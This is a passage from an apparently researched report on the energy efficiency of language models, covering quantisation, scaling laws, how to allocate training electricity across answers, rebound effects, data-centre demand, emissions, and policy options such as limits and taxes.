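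Whether the 8-bit version saves energy depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Chung and colleagues found that with 8 to 16 simultaneous requests, it used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. The 8-bit versions add steps that convert numbers between formats, and small batches leave much of the chip's faster 8-bit hardware idle, so someone running a model for one person might save no energy.

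The benefit of going below 8 bits is less certain. Alizadeh and colleagues found that most models on their frontier used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, often with nearly the accuracy of the 16-bit versions. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured a loss of 5.5 points at 4 bits on a harder test, and Abkin and colleagues found that some agents used more energy per completed task at 4 bits than at 8.

### Other chips and newer models

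Ranking models by energy use gives similar results on different hardware. Yang and Armour ran the middle group on four platforms, and the energy rankings from those platforms had a correlation of 0.99. The frontier contained the same configurations on every platform, give or take one. The amount of energy used varied much more. Compared with the RTX PRO 6000, a pair of older RTX A6000 chips used about twice as much energy, and Nvidia's GB10 used 53% to 62% as much.

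The GB10's apparent saving comes from a figure that leaves out the computer's memory, which the RTX PRO 6000's sensor includes. When the team counted the GB10's whole package, the GB10 used 3% more energy than the RTX PRO 6000. The wider measurement hardly affected the comparison between models.

Rankings may be less stable where users need fast replies. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at the same response speed. The B200 used a median of 35% less energy for language models, but individual models ranged from 82% less to 53% more. Yang and Armour set no limit on response time, so their 0.99 may not apply to a service that has to answer quickly.

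Electricity also costs little compared with the chips. For the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000, Yang and Armour estimate a purchase price of roughly $24,000 to $34,000 and an electricity bill of $500 to $1,700 a year at 20 cents per kWh. The chips' owner therefore has more reason to care about speed than energy use, even though emissions depend on energy use.

Newer models scored higher but were not clearly more efficient. Yang and Armour found no trend in energy per point of score by release date. They also compared 30 models with successors of about the same size from the same family. Without thinking, the newer model scored a median of 7.6 points higher for about the same energy. With thinking, it scored 1.3 points lower and used 6% less energy. Few of the models were released before mid-2025, so the study provides little evidence about longer trends.

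Neither Yang and Armour nor the other teams measured the most capable models, which are the ones supporters of scaling have in mind. Yang and Armour stopped at 400 billion parameters because larger open models were beyond their budget, and they couldn't measure the energy use of closed ones. Outsiders can only estimate it. The Sustainable AI Group, for example, estimates that the companies' top models use four times as much energy as their light ones, but such estimates don't include accuracy measured on the same work.

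## Counting the electricity used in training

Yang and Armour, like most teams that compare accuracy with electricity, measured only finished models, so their curves leave out the electricity that developers used to build the models. If few people use a model, building it can account for most of the electricity it ever uses.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out how a language model's performance depends on its size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and his co-authors trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so a perplexity of 10 is a loss of about 2.3. With the best choice of model size for each training budget, they found that

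loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the number of operations used in training. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.05), or 2^20, which is about a million times the computation. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived a value of 0.054 from their other equations, which gives about 375,000 times.

A later paper, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), surveyed the literature and found a value near 0.05 in nearly every study that fits a curve of this form.

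Converting computation into electricity requires a figure for the chips' efficiency, and *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open model from Switzerland, provides one. Training the version with 70 billion parameters took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 5 GWh for the computing hardware alone, which is 0.37 trillion operations per joule. At that rate, training a small model with 10^21 operations takes about 740 kWh. Training a model with half the loss would take about 780 GWh.

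### Why a million-fold increase overstates the cost

Part of the loss can't be removed, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word in a text. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their trend had to level off for this reason, and guessed very roughly that the lowest possible loss was about 1.7. Their equation predicts a loss of 2.35 for the small model in the example. Half of that is below 1.2, which no amount of electricity would reach if the guess is right.

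Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor in their formula. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it learns from more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer divides each budget between N and D in the best way, the two removable terms together fall as C^(−0.154). Halving them takes about 90 times the computation, which is a large increase but far less than a million-fold one.

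Even with the floor included, the formula implies that ten times the computation lowers the total loss by only about 4% at the size of the models in the table below. But the distance to the floor is probably the better measure of progress. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small decrease in this distance could significantly improve what a model can do.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use more computation. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to the Kaplan team's training schedule, which had made models trained on less text look worse than they should. To test their rule, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as DeepMind's larger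 Gopher. The loss figures in the table come from applying their formula to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, including the floor of 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | about 60% | 67.5% |

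The total loss differs by about 3%, but Chinchilla correctly answered over seven more questions in every hundred. Loss is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a task. A less capable model can even have a lower loss, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did compared with o3.

The figure of 90 is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and disputed their fitted values and confidence intervals.

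### Using more electricity in training to save it later

The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training computation, without counting the electricity needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more text than the rule gives. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after about 14 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.5 times Chinchilla's training computation, or 0.2 GWh more electricity at the Apertus rate, for a model a seventh of the size.

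Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.09 Wh per answer for a model with 70 billion parameters. If electricity use falls in proportion to size, each answer from the smaller model saves almost 0.08 Wh, and the savings exceed the electricity used in the extra training after fewer than 3 billion answers. The exact numbers depend on the disputed formula, but developers do train this way. Apertus 70B is the same size as Chinchilla but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many.

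A ratio that counts only inference includes the saving on each answer but not the extra training that produced it.

### How fast computation grows as errors fall

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. They fitted curves in which computation grows as a power of the inverse of the test error rate.

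In theory, training computation should grow with at least the fourth power of the reduction in error. Halving the error takes at least four times as much data, and models of this kind need more parameters as the data grows, so the number of parameters also rises at least fourfold. Training computation depends on the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold (2^4). The published systems needed much more computation than this.

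| Task | How the team counted computation | Fitted power | Increase needed to halve the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | | 4 | 16 times |
| Question answering | Training hardware × time | 7.7 | 210 times |
| Image classification | Operations for one image | 9 | 510 times |
| Image classification | Training hardware × time | about 14 | 16,000 times |
| Object detection, finding names in text, English–French translation | Training hardware × time | around 50 | 10^15 times |

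Thompson and colleagues used these curves to project that cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image test, from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion. They didn't expect anyone to spend that much, and gave the figure to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

The projections are much less certain than the finding that accuracy had depended on computation. An exponential curve fitted the past data about as well and implied 10^13 times the computation for the same target. The ImageNet fit for operations per image explained 43% of the variation between systems, leaving more than half to other factors. Researchers had also designed many of these systems to win on accuracy with little regard for computation, which makes the curves steeper than they would be for developers trying to save it. Thompson and colleagues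 found that three years of better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 2.2-fold a year. This is well below the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

These curves also show why dividing accuracy by training electricity alone gives a useless ranking. Suppose a question-answering model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, which halves its errors. If that takes 210 times the electricity, its accuracy per training kilowatt-hour falls by a factor of almost 190. The ratio would nearly always rank the model with the least training first.

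*Revisiting Training Scale* (Dwyer, 2026) has this problem. Dwyer trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens, with 50 runs for each amount. He calculated efficiency as the inverse of perplexity, multiplied by some constants and divided by the product of parameters, tokens and power. Efficiency fell steadily as the token count rose, and Dwyer concludes that more training may waste energy even when performance improves slightly.

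But the number of tokens is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the result unless perplexity or power changes. Perplexity changed little, so the fall was almost automatic. Dwyer also found that the chip drew more power in longer runs. Part of that increase may come from the method. The software measured power at the start of each run, before the chip was busy, and then once a minute, so the first reading counts for more in a short run. The largest run processed 6 million tokens in total, so the results are weak evidence about models that learn from trillions.

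### Spreading training over answers

A better method divides the training electricity among all the answers a model will ever give. If T is the electricity used in training, N the number of answers over the model's life, e the electricity per answer and a the share of answers that are correct, then

electricity per correct answer = (T ÷ N + e) ÷ a

Suppose training takes 10 GWh, or 10 billion Wh. If the model gives 10 billion answers, training adds 1 Wh to each. Over a trillion answers, it adds 0.01 Wh. If generating each answer takes 0.3 Wh, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for a ChatGPT query, and 80% of answers are correct, the total is 1.6 Wh per correct answer in the first case and 0.39 Wh in the second. Training and use take equal amounts of electricity when the number of answers (N) equals the training electricity (T) divided by the electricity used to generate each answer (e), which is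 about 33 billion answers here.

T and e should cover the same equipment. If the training figure covered only the chips and the figure per answer covered the whole data centre, training's share of the electricity would look too small.

Dividing by the number of answers also has a drawback, because a one-line reply gets the same share of the training electricity as an agent's hour of work. Developers could instead divide the training electricity in proportion to the electricity each answer uses. If a model uses 10 GWh in training and 40 GWh in all its answers, this would add a quarter to the electricity counted for each answer.

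### Published training figures

Few developers of leading models publish enough to calculate T, though open developers publish more. Stanford HAI (2026), a university AI institute, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* includes Meta's description of the Llama 3.1 models, which gives 39.3 million chip-hours of training for the whole family. Subtracting the hours for the two smaller models leaves about 30.8 million for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. If the chips drew their maximum of 700 W throughout, they used about 21.6 GWh. Chips rarely draw that much throughout training, but this estimate also leaves out the rest of the data centre, so the two errors partly cancel.

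Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give the most complete account in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They measured the electricity used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. They recorded the chips' power more than once a second and multiplied by 2.09 to include the servers, networking and cooling.

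Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used 310 GWh. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by 700 W, by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and similar overhead, and by 0.75 because chips draw less than their maximum power. The chip-hour figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it is based on vague public statements by xAI.

| Training | Electricity (GWh) | Equipment counted | Wh per answer over 10 billion answers | Wh per answer over 1 trillion answers |
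|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, final runs | 1.95 | Whole data centre | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Apertus 70B, main run | 5 | Computing hardware | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Olmo 3, whole project | 12.3 | Whole data centre | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, final run | 21.6 | Chips at maximum power | 2.2 | 0.022 |
| Grok 4 | 310 | Whole data centre (estimate) | 31 | 0.31 |

For the open models, training adds little electricity per answer if it is divided among a trillion answers. For Grok 4, the training electricity per answer would still be about as large as the electricity for one ChatGPT query. The developer of an open model also can't find out the number of answers, N, because anyone can download the model and run it privately.

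### Experiments and failed runs

The final runs for Olmo 3 used less than a sixth of the project's electricity. Morrison and colleagues' emissions figures imply that about 8.3 GWh went to development, which includes failed runs, comparisons of training recipes and searches for good settings. Another 2 GWh went to generating artificial training data with other models. Excluding data generation, development took 82% of the chip-hours, compared with about half in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of the same developer's models.

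Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages in modern training, since each stage needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in the first and largest stage, and more than 91% in the later stages.

The reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model used 98 MWh of electricity in its separate later training stages, 17 times as much as the ordinary version, which used 6 MWh. Most of the 98 MWh went to generating practice answers for reinforcement learning, and these answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The earlier stages, which both versions share, took about 1,500 MWh, so the reasoning training added only about 6% to the electricity used in the model's final runs. The reasoning version's longer answers probably matter more to total electricity use once people start using it.

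Companies closer to the frontier show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. These are shares of spending rather than electricity, and each rests on rough assumptions about chip prices and how heavily the chips were used.

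If Grok 4's final run made up the same share of its developer's total, that total would be between 1,400 and 3,200 GWh, or 1.4 to 3.2 Wh per answer over a trillion answers. That is probably too much to assign to one model, because companies also use experiments to prepare later models. There is no obvious rule for dividing the electricity used in a failed experiment between the model it delayed and the later models that benefited from it. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least a multiplier, such as "development used five times as much electricity as the final run", so that readers can decide how much to count.

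### How long a model stays in use

Developers replace models quickly, which limits N. If a model that took as much electricity to train as Grok 4 gave a billion answers a day, training would come to 1.7 Wh per answer after six months and 0.28 Wh after three years. Few models are likely to get that much use, and a company that offers several models at once divides its users between them.

Companies seldom publish how much their models are used. Mistral AI, a French developer, gives a single total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training its model Large 2 and running it for 18 months. This total covers actual use, but because it combines training and use, a reader can't predict from it how much another year of use would add.

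Comparing a company's total computing for development with its computing for users avoids the need to estimate model lifetimes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. On that basis, an answer that uses 0.3 Wh has a development share of another 0.3 Wh, for a total of 0.6 Wh. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the same total for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of development. Another Epoch AI estimate divides AI's power use about equally between training, experiments and inference, which would raise the total to 0.9 Wh per answer.

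This method automatically accounts for failed runs, abandoned models and models' short lifetimes, but it assigns the electricity used to develop next year's models to this year's users. When a company is growing fast, much of that electricity goes to models that will have far more users, so the method overstates the development electricity behind each current answer. OpenAI's computing capacity, for example, roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts.

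### Models built from other models

Developers often start from an existing model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss team continued training its earlier models instead of starting again. The recorded runs took about 1.1 GWh, compared with roughly 5 GWh for the first version, though the team's whole allocation for the project was about 5 GWh. Counting only the 1.1 GWh understates the electricity needed to produce the new model, because it couldn't exist without the old one.

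Distillation raises the same problem. Suppose a large model takes 300 GWh to train and gives 100 billion answers itself, while small models distilled from it give another 900 billion. Dividing the 300 GWh among only the large model's answers adds 3 Wh to each, and the small models then appear to need almost no electricity for training. Dividing it among all trillion answers adds 0.3 Wh to each. Counting the full 300 GWh against both groups would count it twice.

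Small models distilled from a large one depend on it, which is a reason to assign them a share of the electricity used to train it. But the developer may have wanted the large model anyway, in which case distillation added only the electricity for generating its answers and training the small models. Sharing is also hard to apply between companies. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. MiniMax couldn't add a share of the electricity used to train Claude to its figures, because Anthropic hasn't published the total.

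How to divide T among answers depends on the decision. For a developer deciding whether to train a new large model, N should include the answers of every model that will be distilled from it, because those answers are benefits of the training. Someone choosing between two finished models can leave out T, because that electricity has already been used, and compare only their accuracy and electricity per answer. However, heavy demand for large models may persuade developers to train more of them.

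## Whether a better ratio lowers total electricity use and emissions

Accuracy per watt-hour does not account for how often people use a model. Total electricity use is the electricity per answer multiplied by the number of answers, and reducing the electricity per answer can increase the number of answers. Suppose a company cuts its electricity use from 1 Wh to 0.2 Wh per answer without losing accuracy, so its accuracy per watt-hour rises fivefold. If its users then ask for 10 billion answers a day instead of 1 billion, its daily electricity use doubles from 1 GWh to 2 GWh.

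When greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, economists call the increase a rebound effect. If the increase more than cancels the saving, they call it Jevons's paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. In an 1865 book on coal, quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024), he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it.

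Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that people may also use AI more as it becomes more efficient, so efficiency alone can't ensure less environmental harm. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the hardware was getting more efficient. Total use can therefore grow alongside efficiency, but this doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth, because buyers may have wanted more chips as models became more useful.

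### When use grows faster than efficiency

Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the electricity per answer and the price both fall by a factor f, and the elasticity is ε, then

change in total electricity = f^ε ÷ f = f^(ε − 1)

The table applies this to the fivefold saving.

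| Price elasticity | Answers, compared with before | Total electricity, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 0.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 1 time |
| 1.11 | 6.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.43 | 10 times | 2 times |

Total electricity use falls if the elasticity of demand is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the total falls by 55% instead of the 80% it would fall if demand stayed the same, so the rebound cancels about 30% of the saving.

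The formula assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as electricity use, but electricity is a small part of what an answer costs. In Yang and Armour's estimates, a chip's purchase price is many times its yearly electricity bill. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, cutting electricity use per answer to a fifth would lower the price by only 8%. Even with an elasticity of 1.43, the number of answers would rise by about 13%, and total electricity use would fall by more than three-quarters.

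The size of the rebound depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Limiting a chip's power saves electricity but no chip time, so it hardly changes the price of using the model. A smaller model or a larger batch saves both, so the price can fall almost as fast as the electricity use.

### What buyers did when prices fell

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open model, so the team could compare their prices and sales while holding the model's quality constant. A seller that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.11% more tokens. The standard error was 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.5.

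Much of that response comes from customers switching sellers, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's own software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's elasticity is well below their estimate and that Jevons's paradox is unlikely in the short run.

The long-run effect on total electricity use and emissions remains uncertain, because companies may take years to decide how to use language models. The price of using a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price that buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to more capable models.

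*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also reports that demand responded weakly to price overall. But people used some very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that those models processed more tokens in total.

These estimates cover buyers who see a price, but *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) describes a rebound that can happen without one. Once a model is cheap to run, companies add it to search engines, office programs and phones, and each addition looks small. Users of a free search engine may then generate AI answers without asking for them. The argument is partly a reply to forecasts, such as the one by Patterson and colleagues, that emissions from training will shrink.

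Developers can also use efficiency savings for more reasoning. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that they would probably put even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency into deeper reasoning and wider deployment. This prediction is consistent with the 3.7-fold rise in energy use that Yang and Armour measured when they turned thinking on.

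### How much electricity data centres use

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 update from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.7% of the world's 28,600 TWh (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, 2026). Data centres accounted for about 8% of the year's growth in world electricity use.

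| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| AI-focused data centres | about 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 25% |

The 465 TWh figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the IEA's projections. The 155 TWh figure is a third of that, because the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, even though the IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Large AI companies reported that their active users tripled over about the same period. If those figures are representative, electricity use per user halved while electricity per task fell to a tenth, so each user ran the equivalent of about five times as many tasks. The calculation is rough, partly because AI-focused data centres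 also use electricity to train models.

The share of this electricity that goes to language models is unknown. Companies don't publish it, and the IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI. Ordinary chat probably accounts for a small part. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries use 0.73 GWh, so a billion queries a day would use 0.27 TWh a year. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. Most of the 155 TWh must therefore go to heavier uses of language models, to training and experiments, and to other kinds of AI.

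Computing capacity is growing faster than electricity use. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The hardware can therefore do more agent work per unit of computing, but demand has so far grown enough that electricity use has still risen.

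### Why forecasts of demand are uncertain

Earlier forecasts of electricity use have often been too high. Luccioni and colleagues cite an IEA forecast that data centres, then using 2% of the world's electricity, would more than double their use by 2026. The agency's newer estimate for 2025 is 1.7%, far below what that forecast implied, though the two figures may not count the same facilities. Dot-com-era predictions of soaring electricity use were also wrong, because forecasters had poor data and underestimated improvements in data centres.

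The IEA says its projection depends on efficiency, the number of users, and the kinds of work they give to AI. The last may be the hardest to predict, since making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If one in a hundred simple chat requests were replaced by a task that used 1,000 times as much energy, total energy use would rise about 11-fold.

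Supply limits growth in the meantime. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks. The agency's projection for 2030 is therefore close to the one it made a year earlier, despite much higher investment. It says growth could be faster after 2030, once companies have relieved the shortages, but a fall in investors' confidence could slow construction.

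During these shortages, a company that can't get more power for its data centre will probably use any electricity it saves to run more chips. Its total use then stays at the limit of its connection, and a better ratio gives it more answers instead of a lower power bill.

### From electricity to emissions

A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant causes far more emissions than one from a dam or a nuclear plant. GLaM's electricity produced about a fifth as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as GPT-3's. The table shows two invented test runs whose carbon figures also differ about fivefold. The data-centre overheads are Google's average and the Sustainable AI Group's assumed figure for an average US data centre.

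| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Electricity used by the servers | 100 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Accuracy per kWh | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Data-centre overhead | 9% | 45% |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh | 80 g | 400 g |
| Total carbon dioxide | 8.7 kg | 58 kg |

The runs have the same accuracy per kWh, but Run B emits 6.7 times as much as Run A. Including the overhead in the ratio would show part of that gap, but not the fivefold difference in emissions per kWh between the grids.

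The carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour also changes by the hour. A grid with many solar panels is cleaner at noon than in the evening, when gas plants often take over. A company can delay a training run until a cleaner hour, but it can't delay a reply to someone who is waiting. It can sometimes send the request to a data centre on a cleaner grid.

Companies' reported emissions are hard to compare because many companies buy clean electricity through long-term contracts. These contracts help finance new wind and solar farms, but the data centre may still draw power from gas plants when the wind drops. Luccioni and colleagues cite an analysis that found emissions from large technology companies' data centres could be more than 600% higher than reported. They also question carbon offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere, because buyers can rarely prove that the cuts wouldn't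 have happened anyway.

Google's figures illustrate the difference between a ratio and a total. According to a company statement quoted in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold and its carbon emissions fell 44-fold, which implies that carbon per unit of energy fell by a quarter. Google also reported, in its 2024 environmental report, that its total emissions were 48% above their 2019 level, mainly because its data centres used more energy. The claims don't conflict, because they cover different periods, but only the second describes the company's effect on the climate.

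The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, or about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes today, or 360 g per kWh. The agency expects electricity use to double by 2030, five years before emissions do, so it assumes the electricity will become cleaner.

### Hardware and water

Electricity figures leave out the emissions from making chips. Luccioni and colleagues report that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, doesn't publish detailed data on its suppliers or processes, so outsiders can't do a full assessment. Chips can last about five years, but companies often replace them sooner to get better performance. They cite an estimate that AI will add 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030.

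Replacing a working chip with a more efficient one improves accuracy per joule immediately, but it lowers total emissions only once the emissions avoided by using less electricity exceed those from manufacturing the new chip. On a grid that emits a fifth as much per kilowatt-hour, this takes five times as long. Early replacement could therefore lower emissions in a region that burns coal but raise them in one that relies on hydropower.

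Data centres also evaporate water to cool their servers. Microsoft's water use rose by 34% between 2021 and 2022, to more than 1.7 billion gallons, and Google's rose by 20%. One estimate is that GPT-3 uses 10 to 50 millilitres of water per query. Evaporation usually takes less electricity than mechanical cooling, so a data centre can use less electricity by using more water. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dry the area is, which accuracy per joule doesn't measure.

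### Work that AI replaces

Higher total electricity use may be worthwhile if people value the extra answers or if AI replaces work that pollutes more. In *Jevons' Paradox*, Masley objects that discussions of AI often treat the paradox as simply bad. On this view, the relevant total is the whole economy's electricity use and emissions, which could fall even as AI's share rose.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity use it projects for all data centres in 2030. But the estimate is weak evidence for running larger language models, because the saving depends on removing barriers such as a lack of skills and data, and much of it comes from software that controls factories, buildings and grids.

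The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The upper end would cancel the potential saving. The agency finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than growth from AI does.

Measured savings are scarcer and smaller. Luccioni and colleagues cite Google data showing that AI-assisted navigation cut map users' emissions by an average of 3.4%. They contrast this result with early work on household and workplace automation, which suggested that the time people saved led them to use more resources overall. Easier driving could also encourage people to make more trips.

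The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that 42% of the studies of particular applications reported that AI improved companies' environmental performance. Many of them inferred AI adoption from indirect signs, so they can't show that AI caused the improvement. The review also found that research on rebound effects was mostly conceptual.

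AI can also make polluting work cheaper, for example by helping companies find and extract oil, as *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out. Microsoft employees estimated that one deal to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels a day could add several times as much carbon to the atmosphere as Microsoft planned to remove that year. Microsoft's carbon accounts left those emissions out.

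A new technology also has to actually replace the old one to save electricity or emissions. An e-reader causes about as much carbon dioxide as 115 printed books, so it lowers emissions only if its owner would otherwise have bought more than that. An AI agent that does a physicist's calculation saves the electricity of the physicist's computer only if the computer is off for the day. If the physicist works on another problem instead, that adds to knowledge but uses as much electricity as before.

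### Limiting the total

A limit on total electricity would stop the rebound directly. If the company in the first example couldn't use more than 1 GWh a day, its fivefold saving would allow five billion answers a day instead of ten billion. Accuracy per joule would still help the company get the most correct answers from a fixed supply. But maximising the ratio alone would favour easy questions, so the company would also need to decide which answers mattered most.

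Governments have so far done more to limit where companies can build data centres than how much electricity they can use. Ireland and the Netherlands have paused construction of new data centres in some regions. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that, with a limited energy budget, governments could encourage uses that serve the United Nations' development goals over personalised advertising. Someone would then have to judge which uses qualify, and companies would have a reason to describe their work as qualifying.

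A tax is the main alternative to a limit. *Position* (2026) proposes one on tokens, mainly to counter economic risks such as unemployment, and notes that it might reduce demand. The rate is hard to choose because it depends on the elasticity. In the first example, where the implied elasticity is 1.43, keeping electricity use at 1 GWh would take a tax of about 62% on the new, lower price. With an elasticity of 1.11, about 17% would be enough. A limit can be set without knowing the elasticity, but it leaves the price uncertain, and a sudden rise in demand could make AI expensive.

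A tax on tokens would also be a poor way to save electricity, because it would charge the same for every token regardless of how much electricity it used. In Luo and colleagues' tests, energy per token varied 63-fold on a single server. A tax on electricity or carbon would reward companies for efficiency.

Total electricity use is easier to check than accuracy per joule, because a meter at the data centre records all the electricity used there. But the meter can't separate language models from other work, and a meter on the grid connection would miss power generated on site. The IEA expects data centres to run on 15 to 27 GW of their own gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States.

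A limit on electricity use in one country could also push data centres into another with a dirtier grid, which would raise emissions without changing the world's total use. Limiting emissions instead would let companies with clean power keep growing, but they could outbid other users for that power, leaving those users to burn more gas. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues for regulation because existing international efforts are voluntary. For example, a coalition that several countries and 37 AI companies formed at the Paris summit promises standards for measuring energy use and research on more efficient products.
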